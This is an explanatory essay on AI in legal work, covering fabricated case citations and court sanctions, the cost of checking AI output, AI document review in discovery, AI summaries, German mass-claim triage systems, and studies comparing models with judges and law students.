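How lawyers respond once someone notices an invented case affects their punishment. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), lawyers blamed invented cases on typing and copying errors, and the court held that this explanation violated their duty of candour. It fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill, the judges wrote that an early admission and apology might have led to a milder punishment.

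### What checking costs

In several cases, lawyers have told judges that they ran out of time to check AI output. Yuvaraj (2025) offers a more general explanation in *The Verification-Value Paradox*. Because lawyers must be honest with the court and not mislead it, any time AI saves them creates a matching need to check its output by hand. He concludes that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. This is best treated as a hypothesis, which is what he calls it in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

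Checking citations could take up all the time AI saves. Suppose AI saves a lawyer four hours in drafting a brief with 30 citations, and each citation takes six minutes to check. Checking them all takes three hours, so she still saves one hour. If each check takes eight minutes, or if the brief has 40 citations, checking takes four hours and she saves no time.

If she skips the checks and each citation independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in the brief is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. At the false citation rates that Liu and colleagues measured, the chance would be 31% for the best ChatGPT model and 87% for GPT-5.1.

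Real errors probably tend to cluster, as they did in Affable's brief, rather than occur independently, and this makes a quick spot check useful. Checking five of the brief's 60 citations at random would have taken about half an hour and had a 75% chance of catching at least one of the 14 fakes. If only one citation in 30 were false, five random checks would catch it just 17% of the time.

The amount of checking needed may also grow. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document than older ones and cite more obscure cases. Half of the cases cited by the GPT-3.5 models had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, while for one GPT-4o model the median was 105. If AI also makes drafting so easy that people file more documents, the total burden rises even when each document gets better. Much of it then falls on opponents, clerks and judges, who have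 to check whatever the filer did not.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) is more optimistic about lawyers, arguing that they now check AI-written briefs because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation cost more than checking does. Fines alone would hardly be enough. The median fine was $3,000 in the American cases involving lawyers where Vaquill found a dollar figure. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the three hours of checking in the example cost $900. With a 45% chance of an error, the expected fine for skipping the checks would reach $900 only if courts imposed a $3,000 fine on at least two in three briefs with a false citation. Only 158 of the 587 entries have a dollar figure above $1, and those are cases where somebody noticed the error. If sanctions do deter lawyers, it is probably because of the small risk of something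 far worse than a fine, such as suspension or the loss of a client's case.

Experience may matter as well. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had already come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. The answers are self-reported, and the link could also arise because students who check more find more fabrications.

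### Can checking be made cheap?

Critics of the verification-value paradox say it treats all legal work as if it were research for a court. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument rests on no new empirical evidence, and that lawyers adopt AI to save time on parts of a file. That seems right. A lawyer who asks AI to clarify a letter she wrote can check the result in a couple of minutes because she already knows what it should say.

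The arithmetic also has a problem, because a lawyer who writes a brief without AI has to read her cases too. If the four hours that AI saved her included reading, the three hours of checking replace that reading. AI has then saved her little time, but the checking isn't extra work. If the four hours were all typing and formatting, she would have needed the three hours of reading either way, and AI saved her the full four hours. To tell which is true, researchers would have to time the reading and the writing separately.

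Software can do most of the checking for invented cases. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, lets developers check all the citations in a brief against the more than 18 million in that database. The Seventh Circuit noted in *Dec* that lawyers can also submit entire briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis for checking.

Yuvaraj anticipates this reply. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj argues that automated systems don't remove the burden of checking, because they may carry the same risks as the AI they check. That fairly describes a chatbot correcting its own quotations, which is what went wrong in Louisiana. It doesn't describe a tool that looks up citations in a list of real cases, because such a tool can miss a genuine case but can't invent one.

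Checking whether a real case supports the point it is cited for is harder, and software usually needs a language model to do it. Suppose all the errors in the example brief are of this kind. If software caught 83% of them, as Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 agent did, the chance that at least one error remains would fall from 45% to about 10%. If the agent also flagged ten sound citations, the lawyer would spend about an hour reading the flagged cases instead of three hours reading every cited case.

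That is a large improvement, and many lawyers would accept a 10% risk of one misdescribed case. But accepting that risk would not satisfy the rule Failla applied, which requires lawyers to read every authority they rely on. Under that rule, software can make the brief more accurate but can't save the lawyer those three hours.

### What experiments have found

Controlled trials can show things about ordinary work that court records can't. Worledge and colleagues review several. In the earliest, from 2024, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students drafting assignments. Access to GPT-4 made the students much faster and changed the quality of their work little or not at all. In a 2025 trial by Tan and colleagues, four software lawyers also saved a lot of time when a specially trained model helped them check whether uses of datasets complied with the datasets' licences. That trial did not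 measure whether the model affected the lawyers' accuracy.

The most informative trial on the effort of checking is by Nielsen and colleagues (2024), with 206 law students who worked on legal complaints. Some received AI summaries, while others received the complaint with important passages highlighted by AI. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. One likely reason is that highlights lead readers to the original words, so they can check as they read, whereas checking a summary requires going back to the document it was supposed to replace.

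These results fit Yuvaraj's hypothesis in one case and contradict it in another, which suggests that the form of the output matters a lot. The settings also had no client, judge or possible fine. Students in an experiment might check less than a practising lawyer because nothing is at stake, or more because someone is watching. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A better test of the paradox would plant known errors in the AI's output, time the checking separately from the drafting, and count how many errors reach the final document.

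### Does a record of checking prove anything?

Courts can't test every brief, so they ask lawyers to follow a procedure and vouch for it. *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts, argues that legal institutions lack evidence about how often AI tools fail and rely instead on training, checklists, approval steps and a duty of careful review. Under these rules, lawyers should understand a tool's limits, but nobody has measured those limits for most legal tasks.

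The paper would judge reliance on AI by how often a person accepts correct output and how often she catches incorrect output. Suppose a firm plants 20 false citations among 200 in a training exercise. One reviewer catches 15 of the false citations (75%) and accepts 171 of the 180 sound ones (95%). If a colleague completes the same checklist but catches only five, the two reviewers' records of the work would look identical.

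Research records can still help establish whether a lawyer checked his sources, as *Flycatcher* shows. To prove that his last invented case was real, Affable's lawyer sent Judge Failla a screenshot of a search. It showed a case with a similar name, a different citation and no connection to the statute he was discussing. The case he should have cited was at the top of the results. The screenshot helped convince Failla that he had not checked. A log of which cases a lawyer opened, and when, could be more reliable evidence. It could disprove a lawyer's claim to have read them, or support an honest lawyer who made a single mistake. Such evidence is more useful for deciding on a sanction than for judging whether a brief is right, since a lawyer can open a case without understanding it.

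A log of checked citations can't show whether the AI left out an authority. In the example brief, if a lawyer searched independently for missing authorities for an hour, that would use up the hour AI had saved.

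## What is lost when AI sorts and summarises the documents?

Judgments are public, so an opponent can look for authorities that a lawyer has missed, but he can't search her client's emails. In the process known as discovery in American civil litigation, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests. The side that holds the documents decides which ones qualify, and the opponent sees only those. Large cases involve far more documents than anyone could read, so software largely determines which ones a person sees.

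### From the instruction to the discarded pile

A review starts with a written protocol that explains which documents count as relevant, or "responsive" in discovery terms. According to *Beyond the Bar*, which describes a GPT-4 review in a live case, a protocol can run from a few pages to dozens. Often a document must do more than match a topic. In a test that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026, a document about opioid sales counted only if it showed compliance with federal rules, a violation of them or reckless disregard for them. Applying that instruction already involves some subsumption.

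Lawyers then label, or "code", a sample of documents. Older systems learn from these labels. In the simplest version, lawyers code one batch and the trained classifier scores the rest. In continuous active learning, the software keeps showing reviewers the unread documents with the highest scores and learns from each new decision. A language model needs no training labels, because it receives the protocol as its prompt and judges each document against it. The coded sample then serves to test the wording of the prompt. Relativity aiR, a tool of this kind, gives a recommendation for each document with a reason and quotations, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* explains. (TAR, technology-assisted review, is the usual name for all these methods.)

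A classifier ranks the documents, so lawyers can set a cut-off by reading down the list until relevant ones become rare. aiR instead sorts them into categories, including "highly responsive", "responsive" and "marginal". Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, found only two workable cut-offs for aiR, one strict and one liberal, and no principled way to choose between them.

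Documents below the cut-off are discarded. To check them, lawyers read a random sample and estimate the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

### A low rate can hide a large loss

Suppose a collection holds 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 are relevant. The system flags 6,000 documents, and 1,600 of those are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
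| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,400 | 6,000 |
| Discarded | 400 | 93,600 | 94,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is 80% (1,600 of 2,000), precision is 27% (1,600 of 6,000) and elusion is 0.43% (400 of 94,000). The side producing the documents can truthfully tell the court that more than 99.5% of the discarded pile is irrelevant, even though a fifth of the relevant documents are in it. Elusion is low mainly because relevant documents were rare, and it would have been only 2% if the lawyers had discarded the whole collection unread.

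Low precision has a different cost. Either somebody reads the 4,400 irrelevant documents to weed them out, or the opponent has to.

### What current systems find

The newest detailed figures for a language model come from the Redgrave test, which used 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. In one workflow, a lawyer wrote the prompts for aiR. In the other, Relativity's older active-learning tool chose documents for a team of 24 people to code. An expert then read a random 1,000 documents without knowing either workflow's results, and judged 73 relevant. The hours and elusion rates below come from *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's own blog by Keeling, one of the researchers. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

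| | aiR | Active learning with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

The newer workflow saved a very large number of hours. The difference in recall is harder to interpret, because a document in the older workflow had to be selected by both the software and a contract lawyer, while one in the newer workflow had to be selected only by the model. Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data on equal terms. When the contract lawyers made the final decision in both workflows, recall was 59.5% for aiR and 64% for active learning. When the software made the final decision in both, recall was 88% for aiR and 97% for active learning. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the active learning tool had sent the reviewers about three quarters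 of the collection.

So most of the loss in the older workflow happened when people read the documents. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents they had accepted. Cormack and Grossman trained another classifier on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, and it roughly matched aiR. They developed that method, so they have a stake in the comparison too.

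They also disagree with Keeling about why precision was low. He attributes it partly to the small share of relevant documents in the collection, about 7%. They reply that in 2009 the older methods reached precision of 67% to 88% and recall of 69% to 87% on collections where at most 1.5% of the documents were relevant. The subjects were different, so this doesn't prove that aiR should have done better, but it does show that precision can be high even when relevant documents are rare.

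All these figures depend on treating one expert's judgment as correct. After the blind reading, the Redgrave team showed him aiR's reasons for flagging 151 documents he had rejected. He changed 10 to relevant and 6 to "borderline". If he was right the second time, his first reading had found 73 of 83 relevant documents, or 88%, about the same as aiR's recall. But Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, points out that nobody showed the expert reasons for dropping documents he had accepted, and that no second expert checked the changes. It is therefore unclear whether aiR's reasons corrected his mistakes or merely persuaded him.

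Such disagreement is normal. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, consider 65% recall with 65% precision a good result, because an expert who read a whole collection would score about that well when measured against another expert's reading. By this standard, the system in the 100,000-document example has high recall and poor precision.

### What a sample of the discarded pile can establish

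In the example, a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents would contain about 6 relevant ones. The 95% confidence interval for the number of relevant documents in the whole discarded pile would then run from about 140 to about 820. Recall could be from 66% to 92%, even if the lawyers know exactly how many of the flagged documents are relevant.

That is enough to rule out the system having missed half of the relevant documents, because a sample from a pile of that size would then have contained about 26 relevant documents instead of 6. But a court can't tell from the sample whether recall was above 75%.

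Many reviews use samples of 385 or about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 to the fact that a sample of that size estimates elusion to within two percentage points. In a 94,000-document pile, two points is 1,880 documents, nearly as many as all the relevant ones in the collection. The actual margin is narrower when relevant documents are this rare, but finding 10 of them in a sample of 2,400 would still only place recall somewhere between about 70% and 90%.

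Repeating the test makes it weaker. Some teams stop when a sample contains no relevant documents, and otherwise retrain the system and draw another sample. In the example, a sample of 385 has a 19% chance of containing none. Over three attempts, the chance that at least one sample contains none is 48%, even if the retraining improved nothing. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes this bias towards stopping when a sample happens to make the review look more complete than it is.

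A larger sample doesn't help if the missed documents were never in the pile being sampled. In the Redgrave test, the usual check of the documents the software had discarded found nothing relevant, so the tool reported 100% recall for a workflow that had found 64% of the relevant documents. The check was nearly right about the software, but it didn't cover the relevant documents that the contract lawyers had read and rejected.

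ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers accept 250,000 and reject 750,000, and the software sets aside the other four million unread. Based on a sample, the unread pile contains an estimated 80,000 relevant documents, which puts recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found, at 76%. But samples of the other two piles show that 10% of the accepted documents are irrelevant and 40% of the rejected ones are relevant, which lowers recall to 37%. A 40% error rate is extreme, but the article also cites a real review in which estimated recall was 91% when only the discarded pile was sampled and 55% when all the piles were.

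Search terms can also cause losses that go unnoticed. Lawyers often use them to shrink the collection before running the software, and overall recall is the recall of each step multiplied together. If search terms had kept only 70% of the relevant documents when the lawyers put together the 100,000, the whole review would have found 56% of them (0.7 × 0.8). Checking the documents the software discarded would not reveal the ones the search terms had already excluded.

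The sample also counts every document equally, regardless of importance. The 400 missing documents might all be routine reports that duplicate others, or they might include an email in which a manager admits the fraud.

### Why courts accept it anyway

American courts have approved machine-assisted review since 2012, when Judge Andrew Peck allowed it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. In 2015 a court called this "black letter law", in a decision quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The first federal ruling on a language model that makes the final decisions came in the summer of 2026, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust class action. LinkedIn planned to run aiR on 204,444 documents and have people check samples from each category. Judge Laurel Beeler applied the same tests as for older tools. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) presents her ruling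 as an extension of his own.

The main reason is that the law requires only a reasonable search at a proportionate cost. Lawyers have never had to find or read every document. Reading is also expensive. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues cite an earlier case in which one party collected 322,524 documents and produced about 24,000, at a total cost of almost $792,000. People who read everything also miss a lot, as the contract lawyers did in the Redgrave test. If courts insisted on human reading, parties would often pay more for a result that is no better.

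This is a good argument for allowing the software, but a weaker one for accepting a particular review without seeing the test results. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* asked for the elusion estimates, the error rates and the number of people checking the samples. Beeler refused, because the agreed discovery order required the parties to disclose only that they were using such a tool, and because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific gap in what they received. They can look for signs of one, such as an email that mentions an attachment nobody produced. But only LinkedIn can sample the discarded documents, so the plaintiffs have to find evidence that something is missing without seeing what was discarded.

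The plaintiffs also never objected to aiR making the final decisions, so the court didn't have to weigh arguments against it. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal was a little more cautious in December 2025. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal found AI review acceptable when it assists human review under rigorous checks, but doubted whether language models could handle the complexity of the case before it.

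Other parties get more information. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, both sides agreed in advance to share their prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates, according to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). In litigation over insulin prices, a judge refused in 2025 to let a defendant check only the documents it had discarded, and ordered samples from the full set. Orders like that address the flaw that the Redgrave test exposed, but they don't set a minimum level of recall.

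### Highlights and summaries

Once a document reaches a person, AI can shorten the reading by highlighting or summarising passages. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, compared the two in the experiment with 206 students from nine American law schools, held between January and April 2022. Each student read three complaints on a screen and answered questions about them. A random draw decided whether they got no AI help, highlighting, a one-sentence summary, or both. Everyone could see the full complaint throughout. Most questions had a right answer in the text, such as the state where a company had its address for service. At the end, the students said whether the plaintiff should win, and why.

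Highlighting cut the average time by 30%, from 22 minutes without AI to just under 16. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly, with no significant difference between them. Summaries alone saved no time, and adding a summary to the highlighting seemed to cancel part of the time saved.

The highlighting was a by-product of a model trained to write one-sentence summaries. The software shaded each word of the complaint according to its weight in producing the summary.

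The poor result for summaries is probably weak evidence about the longer ones that lawyers use now. A single sentence about a breach of contract can't include an address for service, so the students had to search the complaint anyway. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a summary is wrong, because Nielsen and colleagues chose only from complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish (58 out of 100). Two of the researchers work for Thomson Reuters, which makes the tool, although their agreement with the company guaranteed academic freedom.

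One of the summaries began "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race". A complaint contains only the plaintiff's side, so the summary stated an allegation as fact. The summaries didn't measurably shift the students' opinions about who should win, but the students had the complaint next to the summary. A judge or a busy partner who reads only the summary could mistake the allegation for a fact.

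Omissions are harder to notice than slanted wording. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise the files of 100 American civil rights cases, the longest about half a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They compared the results with summaries by legal experts, who spend one to four hours on each, using a checklist of 26 items such as the parties, the filing date and the remedies sought. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 55.3% recall, meaning that it left out or only partly matched nearly half of the checklist details that the experts had included. Its precision was 66.6%, but a true detail counted against a model if the expert had not mentioned it, so this doesn't mean that a third of its details were false.

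The summaries usually included filing dates but often left out settlements and related cases, and they got worse as the files got longer. The models had the checklist of what the experts wanted. When models went through the files in pieces and extracted the items one by one, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the best models' summaries. This suggests that the models could have found much of the missing information. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well leave out less.

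A summary can favour one side just by leaving something out. In the debt case, the sentence "the account history shows a credit in March 2019" is true, and the credit appears on page 41. But the sentence supports the buyer if the summary omits the March 2018 payment. A reader who checks page 41 would probably see the earlier payment too.

### When courts sort mass claims

Courts also receive more than they can read. Krüger, Vogelgesang and colleagues (2023) report in *Was kann das Recht von der Rechtsinformatik erwarten?* that about 51,000 lawsuits against Volkswagen and Audi over manipulated diesel cars were pending in Germany in November 2020. Law firms copied and pasted together briefs of hundreds of pages, and some passages had nothing to do with the case.

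Two German court projects help with this kind of work. OLGA helps judges at the higher regional court in Stuttgart with diesel appeals. It extracts features such as engine type from the lower court's judgment and the briefs, and groups similar appeals so that judges can find and handle them together. Frauke, a project of the local court in Frankfurt, deals with claims by air passengers. It extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay, and offers the judge standard passages from the court's earlier judgments. The judge decides the outcome and assembles the judgment from these passages.

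Extraction of this kind doesn't require a language model. *Einsatz von KI und algorithmischen Systemen in der Justiz* (2022), a background paper by the Oberlandesgerichte Nürnberg and Celle for the presidents of Germany's highest civil courts, notes that fixed rules, statistics or neural networks can all pick out terms from a text. The kind of feature the software picks out matters more to the judge. The file states the engine type, so nobody has to apply a rule to find it, but the cause of a delay is often in dispute, and the claim may depend on it.

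European law entitles passengers to a fixed sum for a long delay. The airline does not have to pay if it proves that extraordinary circumstances caused the delay and that it could not have avoided it even by taking all reasonable measures. Suppose a storm delays a morning flight, and the crew then reaches its legal limit on working hours before it can fly the evening flight. The airline blames the storm in its brief, but the passenger states on page 14 of theirs that a reserve crew was waiting at the airport.

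A system that groups claims by cause could put this one under "weather". The judge then sees it among dozens of storm cases, with text modules from judgments that refused compensation. Labelling the claim this way has already settled the first element, whether the circumstances were extraordinary. The modules also contain an answer to the second, but they come from cases where the airline could do nothing about the delay, and nobody has considered the reserve crew in this one.

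The judge signs the judgment and can reject the label, but she first has to notice that the case doesn't belong in its group. The grouping makes her less likely to notice, because it is meant to let her treat the cases alike. A label such as "weather" also covers two elements without showing either of them. The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for court staff at least gives a separate answer for each requirement, so a reader can see which ones it has addressed.

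To test whether such a system sorts correctly, a court could borrow the check from discovery and have a second judge read a random sample from each group without seeing the label. Measuring the time saved per case would not show this. If 5% of the claims under "weather" didn't belong there, a sample of 100 would contain about five of them. The check would matter most for small claims, because another court may never review a sorting mistake. A single passenger can claim at most €600, which in Germany is too little for an appeal without special permission.

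## How well does AI apply legal rules to facts?

Putting the passenger's claim under "weather" applied part of a rule, since it treated the cause of the delay as extraordinary. Software can also apply a whole rule openly, either by running conditions that a programmer coded in advance or by using a language model to read the facts and the rule and write a conclusion. The main difference between the two methods is who translates the facts into legal terms.

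### Coded rules and language models

The time limit in the debt case can be written as one line of code that refuses judgment if the buyer filed more than four years after the last payment. The program applies it the same way every time, and anyone can read the line that produced the result. But as with the German online forms for flight claims, whoever enters the date of the last payment has already decided whether the cancelled late fee was a payment.

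A language model can work directly from the account history, pick out a date and conclude that the buyer sued too late. This makes it far more flexible, but nobody has to stop and think about the cancelled fee. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner said it was unclear whether the reasons a model gives are what led to its decision.

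Developers can combine the two methods by having a model supply the dates and code count the years. This makes the arithmetic reliable, but the result still depends on how the model treated the cancelled fee.

### Is the hard part logic or meaning?

Lawyers argued about automating subsumption, the application of legal rules to facts, long before language models could attempt it. Kotsoglou (2014), in *Subsumtionsautomat 2.0*, reviewed a German book that proposed formalising the law so that computers could work out people's legal duties. The book treated this as a problem of meaning rather than logic. Kotsoglou agreed but thought the problem had no solution.

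Formal logic requires a term to refer to the same thing wherever it appears, but a legal term can mean different things in different laws. The German word *Ladung* means a vehicle's load in the road traffic regulations and a summons in the code of criminal procedure. A programmer can solve that problem with two labels. Kotsoglou also gives a harder example, in which someone crushes stink bombs in a cinema to drive out the audience and a court must decide whether this is criminal coercion. Lawyers deal with such a case by developing a more specific criterion, here whether the person made it intolerable to stay. The facts then fit that criterion easily.

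Kotsoglou saw developing such criteria as the real legal work. In support, he cited the book's statement that a legal expert must supply and maintain the formalised rules. He also argued that a logic built on truth values doesn't suit legal norms, because a norm states what ought to happen and so is neither true nor false.

One reply is that many claims need no new criterion. An expert can code the rules on flight delays once for thousands of passengers to use. This is a good defence of coded rules for narrow, repetitive claims, but it doesn't cover the stink bombs, and passengers still have to say what caused the delay.

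Language models allow a stronger reply because they don't need words to have fixed meanings. They learn how people use words in different contexts, so they can usually tell whether a word means a load or a summons. In Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, a speaker named Frederick argues that prediction is an advantage here. As a textualist, she reads a law according to the ordinary meaning of its words, and she argues that how people use words is an empirical matter that a model could predict from good data. A US appellate judge tried something similar when he asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

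This answers the objection about meaning better than the one about values. Usage may settle what people call landscaping, but not how unpleasant a cinema must become before driving people out of it is a crime. A model can still propose a criterion, because it has learned from many court judgments that propose one. Researchers can test whether its proposals are any good.

### A German law exam for 12 systems

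Nagl and colleagues ran such a test in May 2026. Their BenGER collection has 596 case tasks, each describing some events and requiring a full written solution. A journal for law students had published 581 of them, from beginners' exercises to state examination cases. Experts wrote the other 15 for the test, along with 531 short questions requiring a yes-or-no answer with reasons. Twelve systems answered without search tools, so they had to recall the statutes.

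GPT-5.4-mini, one of the 12 systems, graded the case solutions, including its own. It received the task, an expert's solution and the answer, but not the name of the answer's author. It scored ten criteria, including the result, the legal basis, the issues spotted, the subsumption (applying the rule to the facts), and the attention given to the difficult points. Seven of these criteria follow the four steps of a German legal opinion and carry 90 of the 100 points. The pass mark is 50 points, equivalent to a 4 on the German scale of 0 to 18. That scale is severe, and about 30% of candidates fail the first state examination.

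| System | Average score, 581 cases | Pass rate, 581 cases | Correct yes/no answers, 531 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8 | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 78% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7 | 76% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5 | 50% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.1 | 45% | 73% |
| Llama 4 | 36.1 | 4% | 77% |

The table shows half of the systems, including the best and one of the two weakest. Llama 4 answered 77% of the short questions correctly, close to GPT-5.4's score. Always answering "yes" would have been right 52% of the time. Yet Llama 4 passed only 4% of the cases, so a system that usually answers short legal questions correctly may still be unable to apply a rule to a longer set of facts.

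The leading systems would pass most of these exams, but without distinction. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 7.3 out of 18. An answer can pass with half the points missing, which is a low standard for anyone whose claim depends on that answer.

Nagl and colleagues flagged about 1,800 of the nearly 7,000 answers to the published cases for one of two typical faults. The leading models tended to write more than 2,000 words and still earn at most half marks for subsumption and for depth on the difficult points. The open models, which anyone can download and run, more often produced a well-structured argument based on the wrong statute. Both faults are easy to miss in a quick reading. Less often, the reasoning and the result differed in quality, for example when a correct result rested on faulty subsumption.

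### People working with AI on the same cases

People, mostly law students, also worked on the 15 new cases and had two hours for each. Whether they could use a language model was decided at random for each task. Everyone could use statutes, legal databases and the internet.

| Who wrote the solution | Solutions | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 65 | 50.0 | 52% |
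| People with AI | 155 | 65.7 | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 15 | 66.6 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 15 | 68.3 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 15 | 69.3 | 93% |

AI raised people's scores by 15.7 points (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 22.4). The gain also appeared among the 23 participants who submitted solutions both with and without AI. The estimate may be too low, because less experienced participants were more likely to skip the tasks they had to do without AI.

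The participants' own contribution is less clear. Their average score with AI was statistically equivalent, to within five points, to that of the three leading models working alone. Some participants may have handed in a model's answer almost unchanged, while others may have improved on the work of a weaker model. The averages can't separate these possibilities because nobody recorded which tools the participants used. The experiment provides no evidence that a student working with a leading model produces a better solution than the model alone, though a practising lawyer might add more than a student does.

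### How far to trust a model's grades

A model assigned these scores, so their accuracy depends on how well it grades. Human grades can be unreliable too. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. The gap between the highest and lowest grade for an answer averaged 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18. The pass mark is 4, so with a gap that size, one grader can fail an answer that another gives a respectable grade. Only 42% of the grades were within one point of the answer's average.

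To check their model grader, Nagl and colleagues had three people grade each of 45 of the solutions to the new cases, without knowing who or what had written them. The model's grades correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76 (1 would be perfect agreement) and typically differed from it by 2.7 grade points. The reviewers' highest and lowest grades for the same solution were 5.2 points apart on average. By the reviewers' grades, AI help raised scores by about 14 points, compared with 15.7 by the model's.

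Similarly, the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that ChatGPT's grades for Posner's contracts exam correlated very highly with his own, although he had given it little guidance.

Graders of this kind seem to do worse on text from a model than on human writing. In BenGER, the correlation fell from 0.76 for answers written by people to 0.64 for those written by models. When Nagl and colleagues tested whether the grading model could replace a human reviewer, it did well enough to stand in for three of the five reviewers on the human answers, but for none of them on the model answers. Five other models they tried as graders also did worse on model answers.

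No person graded the models' answers to the 581 published cases, and the pass rates of 76% to 83% could move several points with a stricter or more lenient grader. The order of the systems is fairly reliable, since all six graders ranked them almost identically. The cases and their solutions were also freely available online, so some systems may have seen them in training.

### Do models follow the law better than judges?

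Exam graders reward students for following the law, but a judge's job may include more than that. Posner and Shivam Saran tested models with experiments that other researchers had run on judges.

In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), GPT-4o decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the defendant was described sympathetically or unsympathetically, and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part in the earlier experiment behaved like GPT-4o.

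Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to take sympathy into account. The model mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the two men edited, concludes that this tendency is built into the model's architecture. A few failed prompts can't establish that, because different training might change the behaviour without changing the architecture.

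Their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the test case, as described in Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in an accident. The participants had to decide which state's law governed the claim. Some applied a rule that points to the state where the accident happened, while others applied a standard that points to the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The researchers also varied the place of the accident and how sympathetic the parties were.

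GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, though the difference could have been due to chance.

This is good evidence that models can apply a settled doctrine more consistently than busy judges do in an experiment. It doesn't show that AI is better than judges in general, because the question was technical and had a textbook answer, and in a real case the judge would have had briefs from both sides and probably a clerk's memo.

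Commentators disagree about whether greater consistency means better judging. A Washington Post column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* says the result shows either how fallible or how wise judges are. Posner leans towards the view that they are wise. In his lecture, he asked whether anyone would want law students as judges, since they apply the law as rigidly as the models do. He added that models learn the "official story" from published opinions, which present a decision as the product of rules and leave out much of what influenced the judge.

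The opposing argument is also strong. If judges are gentler with a sympathetic defendant, they are harsher with an unsympathetic one for the same acts, and to the second defendant that looks less like wisdom. Wisdom also can't explain why a judge would misread where an accident happened.

Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion that the law allows. The results under the rule are therefore better evidence of human error than the results under the standard, where it is hard to tell error from discretion. Researchers could help distinguish the two by showing judges their own departures afterwards and asking which they still defend.

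AI models can also give opposite advice about the same contract, even when each model is consistent. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports on 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems about whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it 3.9% of the time.

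### Too rigid or too free

Posner's experiments can show that a model ignores sympathy, but not whether it ignores circumstances that the law requires courts to weigh. In criminal cases, those circumstances often determine the sentence. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, with audio, images and text as evidence. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments. The first records what the court decided, the second applies the statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances, and the third argues from the story of the case on grounds that the law doesn't support.

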